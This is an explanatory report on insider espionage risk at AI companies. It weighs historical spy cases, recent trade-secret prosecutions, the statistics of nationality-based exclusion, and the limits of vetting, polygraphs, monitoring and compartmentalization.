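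Klaus Fuchs was the one foreigner among the known wartime spies at Los Alamos. He joined the German Communist Party as a student, fled the Nazis in 1933 and became a British citizen in 1942, when he was already passing British bomb research to Soviet intelligence. Wellerstein attributes his spying entirely to ideology. At Los Alamos, Fuchs gave the Soviets much of their understanding of implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates, and passed on work on the hydrogen bomb. American codebreakers exposed him in 1949 by reading old Soviet telegrams. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years.

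David Greenglass, an Army machinist from New York, made parts for the implosion experiments. He belonged to a communist family circle, where his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him. He handed over sketches of the explosive lenses that shaped the blast. The FBI found him through Harry Gold, the courier he shared with Fuchs. Gold told the agents everything because, according to Wellerstein, he wanted them to like him. Greenglass pleaded guilty and testified against his sister and her husband.

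Theodore Hall, also from New York, was 19 and the youngest scientist at Los Alamos when he decided to give the Soviets information about the bomb. Nobody recruited him. Half a century later he said he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly, but Wellerstein is suspicious of so late an explanation and thinks ego may have mattered as much. The decoded telegrams pointed to Hall too, but he had used a different courier, so Gold's testimony was no use against him, and prosecutors never charged him.

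George Koval was an American citizen from Sioux City, Iowa, whose family moved to the Soviet Union in 1932. Soviet military intelligence trained him and sent him back to the United States, where the Army drafted him and posted him to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and then to Dayton, Ohio. As a radiation safety officer, he could go almost anywhere at these sites. He reported on the production of polonium, which the bomb needed to start its chain reaction. He left the United States in 1948, and the public learned of him only in 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous medal.

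Three of the four were American by birth, and all four had official permission to be where they were. But most people on the project were Americans, so a fair comparison must account for the size of each group. Fuchs was one of about twenty members of the British mission, while Hall and Greenglass were two of more than 2,000 people at the laboratory. That makes a member of the British mission about fifty times as likely to have spied, though without Fuchs the figure would be zero. It also shrinks if immigrants are compared with the US-born, because Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller were immigrants too.

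The four spies had Communist sympathies in common more than nationality. Asking about politics would have raised doubts about most of them, but also about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, who most historians believe was not a spy.

### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee was a naturalized American from Taiwan who had worked at Los Alamos for two decades with a high-level clearance. In the late 1990s, investigators who believed that China had obtained the design of an American warhead settled on him as a suspect. They never showed that he had given China anything, but they found that he had copied nuclear weapons simulation codes from the classified network onto an unprotected computer and portable tapes. They couldn't find some of the tapes, which Lee said he had destroyed.

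In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee, a former Los Alamos scientist, on 59 counts, none of them for passing information to a foreign government. He spent about nine months in jail awaiting trial, most of it in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining defense information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge apologized for how the government had held him.

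Robert Vrooman, the laboratory's former head of counterintelligence, said that Lee's ethnicity had been a major reason for suspecting him, which the government denied. Lee is a poor example for either side of the argument, because he broke serious rules and his motive remains unclear. But a study would be wrong to record him as a Chinese spy or as a foreign citizen.

### Linwei Ding and the verdict that changed

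Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. The pages described the chips, networking cards and software that turn thousands of processors into one machine for training AI models, but he took no model weights.

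He was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup when the thefts began, and he later founded his own company in China. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, saying he would help China reach international standards in computing power.

The 2024 indictment describes how Google discovered Ding's uploads. The company questioned him in December 2023 about a recent upload, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Later that month, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a startup. It then searched his network activity and found uploads that had begun a year and a half earlier.

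On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions and upheld the other seven. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he saw only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" and no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for it. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

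Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison and ordered to pay about $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives his fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, but the State Department sanctioned his business network in October, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

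Based on the court's findings, Ding was a thief who wanted to get rich, which makes him a self-motivated insider rather than a foreign agent. His nationality still mattered, because a Chinese engineer with contacts in Beijing and Shanghai can sell a copy of Google's supercomputer to investors there much more easily than an engineer from Ohio can. A ban on Chinese nationals might therefore have stopped him, even though the premise about state coercion doesn't fit his case.

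### Two accusations

Xuechen Li's case involves no foreign beneficiary. Li, a Chinese citizen with a Stanford doctorate, was among the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He could reach components across all of its technology, according to PPC Land's summary of the complaint. xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging that he had uploaded confidential files to his own storage on July 25, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI, another American company. The complaint also says he admitted taking files, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Ex-Engineer For Allegedly Taking Secrets To OpenAI*, which cites Reuters. A fair number of American engineers have faced similar suits after changing jobs.

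xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 because it pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight xAI employees who had left for it at about the same time (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) has the ruling). She let xAI try again and dismissed the new version in June, finding, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported, that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything. Neither ruling settles what Li did, which is the subject of the separate suit against him.

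Abdulrahman Alfozan's case looks more like classic espionage, if prosecutors are right. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to use it. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

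Alfozan is charged with a single count of trying to intercept conversations, not with espionage or acting for a foreign government. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports prosecutors' claims in filings that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him for a new AI venture, and that he had said he would stay at OpenAI until his stock vested. According to a court filing cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

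They have not said what Alfozan meant to do with the recordings. His wife and infant son left the country the day after his arrest on tickets that a Saudi military official had booked. The defense says the official is a relative by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem (凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026)). His lawyers also say he had bought the family's one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for two months of paternity leave. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6. Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that a court had earlier refused to release him, but that he was out on bond by late November.

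Alfozan had at least been through the government background checks involved in getting a green card, which he had held since 2020. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and studied at MIT and Berkeley. His naturalization interview was due in November, so if the recorder had gone undetected for a few more months, the man prosecutors describe might have been an American citizen.

### What a passport rule would have done

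The table compares each case with the two nationality rules from the argument for cleared citizens. It leaves out any effect of the clearance investigation itself. It also adds Chenguang Gong, an engineer from San Jose with US and Chinese citizenship. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, and the Department of Justice later announced his 46-month sentence. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company whose technology helps the US government detect missile launches.

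| Person | Citizenship at the time | US citizens only | Ban on nationals of rival states | What courts have decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | British, formerly German | Out | In | Guilty |
| Hall | US | In | In | Never charged |
| Greenglass | US | In | In | Guilty |
| Koval | US, with a Soviet past | In | In, on his papers | Never tried |
| Lee | US, formerly Taiwanese | In | In | Guilty of unlawful retention only |
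| Gong | US and Chinese | In | In | Guilty of theft |
| Ding | Chinese | Out | Out, unless he had a green card | Guilty of theft, appealing |
| Li | Chinese | Out | Out, unless he had a green card | No ruling on him in the OpenAI suit |
| Alfozan | Saudi, with a green card | Out | In | Awaiting trial |

The ban that the senators favor would have kept out at most two of the nine, and no court has found that either of them spied for a state. It would have missed Alfozan both because he had a green card and because Saudi Arabia is not on the GATE Act's list. A citizens-only rule would have done better, keeping out everyone accused at an AI company. But it would also exclude a very large share of those companies' employees, and because noncitizens are so large a share, any list of suspects there would include many of them.

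Identity documents can also be false. Anthropic's warning about job applicants with invented identities applies here, because someone who lies about his name can lie about his passport. North Korean workers have taken remote jobs at American companies by using the identities of real Americans, and a nationality rule would classify them as U.S. citizens.

### Counting more than nine people

None of the larger counts of spies measures risk inside a laboratory. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors immigration, published the broadest in 2021. He identified about 1,500 people who spied or committed related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. About 60 percent were native-born Americans and about 39 percent were immigrants. Immigrants made up about an eighth of the population over those years, so an immigrant was roughly five times as likely to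 appear on the list as a native-born American.

Most people, however, have no secrets to steal. Immigrants hold about a quarter of American jobs in science and engineering. If that is closer to their share of the people with access, the same 39 percent makes them only about twice as likely to spy as the US-born. The true figure may be higher, because classified work is mostly closed to noncitizens, so in the government cases that dominate the list immigrants had less access than their share of jobs suggests. An estimate for all immigrants also combines Canadians with Chinese, while the senators' argument concerns only Chinese immigrants.

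The Defense Department's personnel security research center, PERSEREC, tracks Americans who have spied since 1947. Its 2008 report, by Katherine Herbig, covered 173 people. Naturalized citizens made up about a third of those who began spying after 1990, a much larger share than before. Only about one US citizen in twenty was naturalized at the time, so naturalized citizens were nearly ten times as likely to spy as citizens by birth, though that estimate is based on only about a dozen naturalized spies.

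Herbig also found that motives changed. Most of the spies who began after 1990 received no money, and divided loyalty replaced greed as the most common reason for spying. This is the best statistical support for the worry about foreign ties, but it doesn't support using citizenship to decide whom to trust, because everyone in the series was American.

Studies of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law used to prosecute Ding, show that the picture of who spies depends heavily on whom the government pursues. The law professor Andrew Chongseh Kim examined cases from 1997 to 2015, inferring defendants' ethnicity from their names. Until 2009 about a sixth of the defendants had Chinese names, and after that about half did. Because names don't indicate citizenship, his figures combine Chinese citizens with Americans of Chinese descent.

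The rise probably means both that more people were stealing for China and that the FBI was looking harder for them. Kim's other finding helps to separate the two causes. About a fifth of defendants with Asian names escaped conviction on any serious charge, compared with about a tenth of those with Western names. If prosecutors had demanded equally strong evidence in every case, the two rates should have been close. The gap suggests that they charged people with Asian names on weaker evidence, as prosecutors later did with many of the academics pursued under the China Initiative.

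Uneven scrutiny inflates a multiplier. If investigators are three times as likely to catch a Chinese thief as an equally guilty American, an observed multiplier of six means a real one of two. Other errors have the opposite effect. Intelligence services train their best agents not to get caught, companies sometimes dismiss a thief quietly to avoid publicity, and people like A. Q. Khan, who went home before anyone arrested him, appear on no list of convictions. If foreign agents escape more often than amateurs who steal for money, the lists understate the risk from foreign states.

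### Excluding 300 people

The effect of excluding staff from a rival state depends heavily on this number. Suppose 300 of the invented facility's 1,000 staff come from such a state, and each of the other 700 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spying while employed there. Those 700 account for 0.07 expected spies. If the 300 are ten times as likely to spy, they account for 0.3, and excluding them removes about 81 percent of the expected spies. If they are only twice as likely, they account for 0.06, and excluding them removes about 46 percent.

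Most of the 46 percent reduction in expected spies comes from having a smaller staff. If the 300 were no more likely to spy than anyone else, excluding them would still remove 30 percent of the expected spies, because they make up 30 percent of the staff. The benefit is smaller if the facility fills the empty posts with people from the lower-risk group.

| How much likelier the 300 are to spy | Expected spies removed, posts left empty | Expected spies removed, posts refilled | People excluded for each spy removed |
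|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 30% | 0% | 10,000 |
| Twice | 46% | 23% | 5,000 |
| Five times | 68% | 55% | 2,000 |
| Ten times | 81% | 73% | 1,000 |

In every row, nearly everyone excluded is innocent. Even at ten times the risk, 999 of every 1,000 people excluded would never have spied, and there is a 74 percent chance that the facility would dismiss all 300 without removing a spy.

That alone does not make the rule irrational, since an airport also searches thousands of innocent people for each weapon it finds. But a search takes a minute, while exclusion deprives the facility of a researcher. The earlier figures were $20 million in added value and $20 billion for a decisive leak. If a substitute has a 1 in 10,000 risk of leaking, refusing the researcher is worthwhile only if the researcher is more than 11 times as likely to leak as the substitute. Someone like A, whose leak would cost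 $2 billion, would have to be more than 101 times as likely.

These thresholds depend on the base rate, which is as uncertain as the multiplier. If the ordinary risk is 1 in 1,000, they fall to 2 and 11, because a given multiplier then adds ten times as many leaks. Someone who believes that spies of every nationality are common at AI companies therefore has a stronger case for excluding foreigners than someone who believes spies are rare, even if both agree on how much likelier foreigners are to spy.

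The table's figures also depend on the rival state giving up recruitment once its citizens are gone. China has recruited Americans too, including the former CIA officer Kevin Mallory, whom a jury convicted in 2018, and Ron Hansen, a former military intelligence officer who pleaded guilty in 2019. If the rival turned to the remaining staff and got back a third of the spies it lost, the benefit at ten times the risk, with posts refilled, would fall from 73 percent to 46 percent.

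### What evidence could settle the multiplier

The three AI company cases are almost no evidence of whether Chinese citizens are likelier to steal than other researchers, even though two of the three people accused are Chinese citizens. Suppose 40 percent of the researchers at these companies are Chinese citizens, which is a guess based on the conference figures for undergraduate degrees. If Chinese citizens are no likelier to steal than anyone else, the chance that exactly two out of three thieves would be Chinese is about 29 percent. If they are ten times as likely, it is about 30 percent. This calculation assumes all three accusations are true, but only Ding's has led to a conviction.

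About twenty well-documented cases could do much better. At the invented facility, about nine of every twenty spies would come from the 300 if the multiplier were two, and about sixteen if it were ten. But it is difficult to find twenty cases that were discovered without scrutinizing one nationality more than another, and to learn how many people of each nationality had the same access.

The Soviet telegrams come closest to such a source. The codebreakers found whoever the messages mentioned, whether or not a security officer had suspected them, and exposed Fuchs, a German refugee, and Hall, a New Yorker, by the same method. Records from defectors have the same advantage. Intelligence agencies may hold comparable material about China's recruits in American technology companies, and they could publish totals by citizenship and type of job without naming anyone.

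AI companies could produce their own evidence sooner. They could audit the file transfers of a random sample of staff, chosen without regard to nationality, and count how often large unexplained copies turn up in each group. They would find many more careless people than spies, and carelessness may not follow nationality the way spying does. But they would at least know how many people they had searched, which a list of convictions doesn't show. If several companies pooled their results and included each person's job, they could also check whether C's colleagues on the servers cause more trouble than A's colleagues in research. There are too few public cases to make that comparison.

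## How well vetting finds spies

Officials had reviewed and admitted every known spy at wartime Los Alamos. The case for graded access relies on vetting doing better with people like A and C. The value of vetting depends on how often it finds spies and how many honest people it stops.

### Clearing C for classified work

Suppose the invented facility takes on a classified government contract, and C, the administrator with access to the model weights, needs a Top Secret clearance to work on it. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, divides vetting into six steps. C can't begin without a government agency as a sponsor, and the agency sets the depth of the investigation by how much damage someone in C's position could do.

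C then fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Lying on it is a federal crime. The agency checks C's details against credit, identity and law enforcement databases. Some agencies grant an interim clearance at this point, so C could be reading secrets before anyone has interviewed C's references.

Next, an investigator checks the answers against records and talks to C and people who know C. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducts more than 95 percent of these investigations and hopes to speed them up. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a human. That would shorten the queue, but searching the same records faster will mostly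 turn up the same information.

An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency, not the investigator, makes the decision by weighing the file against 13 national guidelines, which cover matters such as allegiance, finances, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Under the guideline on foreign influence, the adjudicator should consider whether a foreign government could put pressure on the applicant through relatives or friends, however loyal the applicant is. C was born in the US but would still have to address concerns about in-laws in Moscow. Adjudicators are supposed to resolve doubts against the applicant, though Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a risk that another rejects.

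A favorable decision only makes C eligible. C can see a particular secret only if the agency also grants the clearance and C's duties require that information. Agencies used to reinvestigate people every five to ten years. Now an automated system continuously checks everyone against seven kinds of data: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and information specific to the agency. C must also report worrying behavior, including a colleague's, and update the questionnaire every five years.

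A and B can't get a clearance, but a 1995 executive order lets an agency show particular classified information to a noncitizen with special expertise if it has a compelling reason. Investigators must be able to cover the previous ten years of the person's life, and the information must be something the United States would release to the person's country. Contractors' staff can see information only up to the Secret level this way. B could probably qualify, since the United States shares a great deal of information with Britain. A couldn't, even after ten years in California with a clean record, because the United States would not release the same information to China.

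### What wartime security caught

The Manhattan Project vetted its staff, opened their mail and listened to their telephone calls. Its counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the official history cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*.

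Most of the leaks seem to have come from careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons about the energy in uranium-235, and agents traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. An employee who leaked usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. The agents also took corrective action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling classified material.

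Manhattan Project security agents caught none of the spies at Los Alamos. Wellerstein points out that for the first five years after the war, nobody outside Soviet intelligence would have mentioned the spies. The agents were good at finding people who talked too much, but the spies had every reason to keep quiet.

One of the best wartime leads came from watching a recruiter. In March 1943 an FBI microphone in the home of Steve Nelson, a Communist Party organizer in Oakland, picked up a man telling him about bomb research at Berkeley. Soviet telegrams later exposed Fuchs and Hall. In both cases the government learned about the insiders by monitoring the people they were dealing with.

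### Q clearances and Oppenheimer

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made vetting a legal requirement for nuclear work in the United States. It created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which covered the design of atomic weapons and the production of their fuel. It required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of people who needed access, and it let a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission decide whether to grant it. The commission called its full approval a "Q" clearance, apparently after the Personnel Security Questionnaire that applicants filled in. The Energy Department still uses the name for access to the most sensitive nuclear weapons information.

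Officials judged the file of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the best-known holder of a Q clearance, three times. In 1943 Army security officers objected to clearing him because his wife, his brother and several friends had been Communists. General Groves overruled them because he thought the project couldn't do without Oppenheimer. In terms of the hiring calculation, Groves valued him so highly that almost no risk could outweigh it. In 1947 the commission reviewed the FBI's file and let Oppenheimer keep his access.

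In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance. A three-member board held hearings the following spring, found him loyal, and still voted two to one against restoring it. The commissioners upheld that decision four to one on June 29, 1954, a day before the clearance would have expired. Most of the evidence about his associations was old. The main new complaint was that he had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The government withheld documents from his lawyers, and the FBI had been listening to his conversations with them. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the 1954 decision, saying the commission had broken its own rules.

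Officials approved Oppenheimer's clearance twice and refused it once on much the same file. Investigators could establish that his brother had been a Communist, but someone still had to decide how much that mattered, and the answer changed with the politics of the people deciding.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Some agencies add a polygraph, a machine that records changes in things like heart rate while a person answers questions. After the Wen Ho Lee affair, Congress ordered polygraph screening at the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Energy Department asked for a scientific review. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates what a screening test can do when spies are rare.

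The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The committee thought a real polygraph would score below 0.90.

Examiners can choose the threshold for failing. If they set it to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. A much more lenient threshold fails only 39 loyal employees but passes eight of the ten spies. With the lenient threshold, the test is nearly useless even though it classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, because a test that passed everybody would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

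The table applies the same error rates to the invented facility, assuming that one of its 1,000 staff is a spy.

| Threshold | Chance that the spy fails | Honest staff who fail | Chance that a person who fails is the spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 80% | About 160 | About 1 in 200 |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 20% | About 4 | About 1 in 20 |

Under the first setting, the facility has to investigate about 160 innocent colleagues. A hospital that screens for a rare disease can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, but the committee found no such follow-up for the polygraph. Under the second setting, the spy probably passes, and a pass only lowers the chance that a given person is the spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250. The committee nevertheless found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that someone who passes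 is clear of suspicion.

Real tests would be less accurate. All 57 studies the committee used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes in which the subjects had little to lose. A screening examiner has to ask more general questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed a secret. A trained agent can also practice ways to beat the polygraph. The committee cited evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others expect them to be guilty. Once colleagues start to suspect Chinese researchers, A may become more likely to fail even when telling the truth.

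The polygraph works much better on a short list of suspects than in mass screening. With an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the guilty, 81 percent of those who fail are guilty if half of the people tested are guilty. If only one in 1,000 is guilty, the figure falls to 0.4 percent. The committee stressed that this arithmetic applies to any method of similar accuracy, so an interview or a questionnaire meant to detect disloyalty would have the same problem.

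Agencies seem to know that they can't use a strict polygraph threshold. The National Research Council reported that 290 of the 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs the Defense Department had given, about 3 percent, produced a significant response or substantive information. A strict threshold would have failed many more people. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved cases, which in practice suspended the officers concerned, some for years. Aldrich Ames, the agency's worst traitor of the period, passed two polygraphs while selling secrets to Moscow.

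An FBI review panel proposed testing only the staff who could do the most damage. At the hypothetical facility, those would be the 15 administrators, of whom two or three honest ones would fail at the strict threshold. The facility could investigate each of them properly. The committee cautioned, however, that testing fewer people doesn't make any given failed result more likely to be correct.

### Spies whom vetting kept out

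A record of known spies includes only those whom vetting missed. Suppose ten foreign agents apply to a facility over a decade and vetting turns nine of them away. Outsiders would hear only about the tenth and conclude that vetting doesn't work. Nobody can count the nine directly, because rejected applicants who meant to spy can't be told apart from the rest.

Vetting probably makes an attack harder. An intelligence service that expects questions about ten years of homes, jobs and travel has to find a candidate with a clean history, invent a history that holds up when investigators call former employers, or recruit somebody who is already inside. The committee thought polygraph screening probably deterred some people and drew confessions from others because they believed the machine worked. It also found surprisingly little research on what produces deterrence, so this defense of vetting is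 plausible but mostly unproven.

A stronger defense of vetting is that most of a background investigation looks for weaknesses, which are far more common than treason and leave records. A credit report will almost always reveal serious debt when a person has it. This becomes a problem only if the facility treats people in debt as suspects. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a spy, and that half of all spies and 5 percent of honest staff have serious debts. Someone with serious debts then has about a 1 in 100 chance of being the spy. The sensible response is to help with the debts or move the person away from the model weights for a while, rather than dismiss them.

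Undisclosed ties can also be evidence of risk, though a researcher who hides a company he runs in Shanghai is a much greater concern than one who forgets to list a cousin there. Investigators can establish such ties from records without judging whether a researcher is lying about his loyalties, but they mostly can't get those records in China.

In the Ames case, financial records succeeded where the polygraph failed. Ames bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a government salary, and for years nobody at the CIA followed this up. By the early 1990s, a small team looking for whoever had betrayed the agency's Soviet sources had a list of people who had known about them. The team found that Ames's bank deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The money could have been found earlier, but it became strong evidence only once the team was checking a short list of names.

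### Watching people who are already inside

Most Americans known to have spied passed their checks honestly and became spies later, so a facility also has to watch people after admitting them. Monitoring software records logins, downloads, file transfers and door entries, which companies can combine with personnel records. The federal standard on which Thiergart and colleagues based their draft notes that conflicts with coworkers and continuing disgruntlement often come before some kinds of insider crime. It also calls for companies to get legal advice before using personnel files in this way, since doing so raises serious privacy questions.

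Whether monitoring can detect a theft depends on what the insider takes. It can detect C copying the weights, but not A explaining a training method to a friend over dinner. Even good logs help only if someone checks them. Google had logs of Linwei Ding's uploads for a year and a half before anyone searched them.

False alarms are a bigger problem for monitoring than for a polygraph, because monitoring tests staff every day. Software that wrongly flagged only one person in 1,000 each working day would be very good, but at a facility with 1,000 staff it would still raise about 250 false alarms a year. If one thief copied files once that year and the software caught it, one alarm in 251 would be real. After a few months of innocent explanations, analysts may well stop reading the alarms carefully.

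Outsiders do not know how often detection software raises false alarms at AI companies. Companies rarely release real logs, so researchers often test the software on artificial ones, such as the widely used set from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division. Error rates measured on simulated employees may not hold for real researchers, who move large files at odd hours as part of their jobs.

If the software monitored only the 15 administrators, the same error rate would produce about four false alarms a year, and somebody could investigate each one the same afternoon. Monitoring is therefore much better suited to guarding the weights against C than to guarding know-how against 400 researchers. Among the researchers it will mostly catch carelessness, as the Army's agents did.

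### What a private employer can't do

A typical commercial background check covers criminal records and past employment, but Gekker and colleagues point out that it can't detect problematic contacts with foreign intelligence or a candidate's susceptibility to coercion. AI companies have tried to make up for this by recruiting people with government security experience. Constantin reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and that a former deputy director of the CIA sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council. But these recruits don't bring access to government files, so a company can't look up whether a candidate's business partner is a known intelligence officer.

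Companies also have weaker means of getting honest answers. An applicant who lies on a government questionnaire risks prosecution, while one who lies on a company's version mainly risks losing the job. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from screening with the polygraph. It does let them request a test from an employee they reasonably suspect of a specific theft, which is the one use the committee's arithmetic supports.

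Several leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs outside investigators. An employer must get a candidate's written permission before asking an outside agency to report on their character. According to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*, the employer must also name the agency and tell the candidate that they can inspect its file and get a copy. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argued that the act can keep companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A planted applicant who asked for the file would learn what the company had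 noticed and which parts of their cover story to fix.

The act gives employers more room than this suggests. Under the section in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the rules on disclosure and consent don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. That helps with an employee already under suspicion, but not with an applicant the company knows nothing about. The version of the law in Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009) also let the agency keep its human sources confidential unless the candidate sued.

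A company could also vet candidates itself. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.53* requires employers who collect public records on a candidate to give the candidate those records too, but it doesn't seem to cover the employer's own interviews or its analysts' conclusions. If so, a company with former intelligence officers on staff can withhold its most sensitive judgments from candidates, while small companies that have to hire an agency can't.

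The right to see the file matters because the candidate has more reason than anyone else to catch its errors, such as confusion with a criminal of the same name or a misunderstood family connection. Oppenheimer's lawyers had to answer evidence they weren't allowed to read. Khawam and Schnabel would have Congress override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs, which would put candidates for those jobs closer to Oppenheimer's position. A fairer version would let someone independent of the company read the whole file and hear appeals.

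Thiergart and colleagues describe their sensitivity levels as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. Because these may not be enough for SL5, they suggest involving the government through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal authority. Gekker and colleagues propose either extending clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs or running selected parts of the clearance investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Running only selected checks suits the invented facility better, since A could undergo them without being a citizen. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked enhanced vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness.

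Government files would help most by shortening the list of suspects. Suppose an agency watching a foreign recruiter told the facility that he had a source among 20 particular researchers. The test whose flags were right once in 200 times across the whole staff would now flag about three honest people, and a person it flagged would have about a one in five chance of being the spy. The shorter list would also make interviews and searches of old logs worthwhile. The vetting help that the White House offered companies in June would be most valuable if it included such warnings.

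Government warnings about an insider depend on a foreign service contacting that person. The government's files would contain nothing about an administrator with a grudge who planned to sell the model weights to the highest bidder. The administrator could also fill in every vetting form truthfully a month before deciding to sell them.

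## What compartments protect and what they slow down

If vetting and monitoring miss a spy, a facility can still limit the damage through compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that each person sees only the part their work requires. This rule, known as need to know, applies even to people the facility trusts.

General Groves compartmentalized the Manhattan Project, and some of its scientists thought this had slowed it down badly. AI companies are now compartmentalizing their own work, and their staff are having much the same argument.

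### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's exception

Groves's officers told workers only what they needed for their own jobs and forbade them to discuss those jobs with anyone except designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. *Security and Secrecy* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) reports that construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, while leading scientists wore white ones and usually knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. The project employed 160,000 people at its peak. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) reports that only Groves and his secretary knew its full scope.

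Scientists disliked the system because they were used to discussing unsolved problems with whoever might help. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia at Los Alamos, and people with white badges could hear there about the laboratory's progress and main difficulties. The laboratory stood on an isolated mesa behind guarded fences, and censors read the mail. Its scientists could therefore talk fairly freely to one another but hardly at all to anyone else, while Groves kept the rest of the project compartmentalized.

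The exception had a price, since Fuchs and Hall were among the scientists inside the fence.

### Szilard's eighteen months

Groves thought compartments made the work faster as well as more secure. He argued in his memoirs that they kept people on their own tasks, because the project existed to produce a weapon and not to satisfy anyone's curiosity. An example from Los Alamos supports his view. Edward Teller was supposed to lead the group working on the mathematics of implosion, but became so absorbed in the idea of a hydrogen bomb that his division leader, Hans Bethe, replaced him in July 1944.

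Leo Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that narrow security rules had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, and that without the delay the United States could have used it against Germany. The first test was in July 1945, so he was claiming that a bomb could have been ready around January 1944, less than a year after the first scientists reached Los Alamos.

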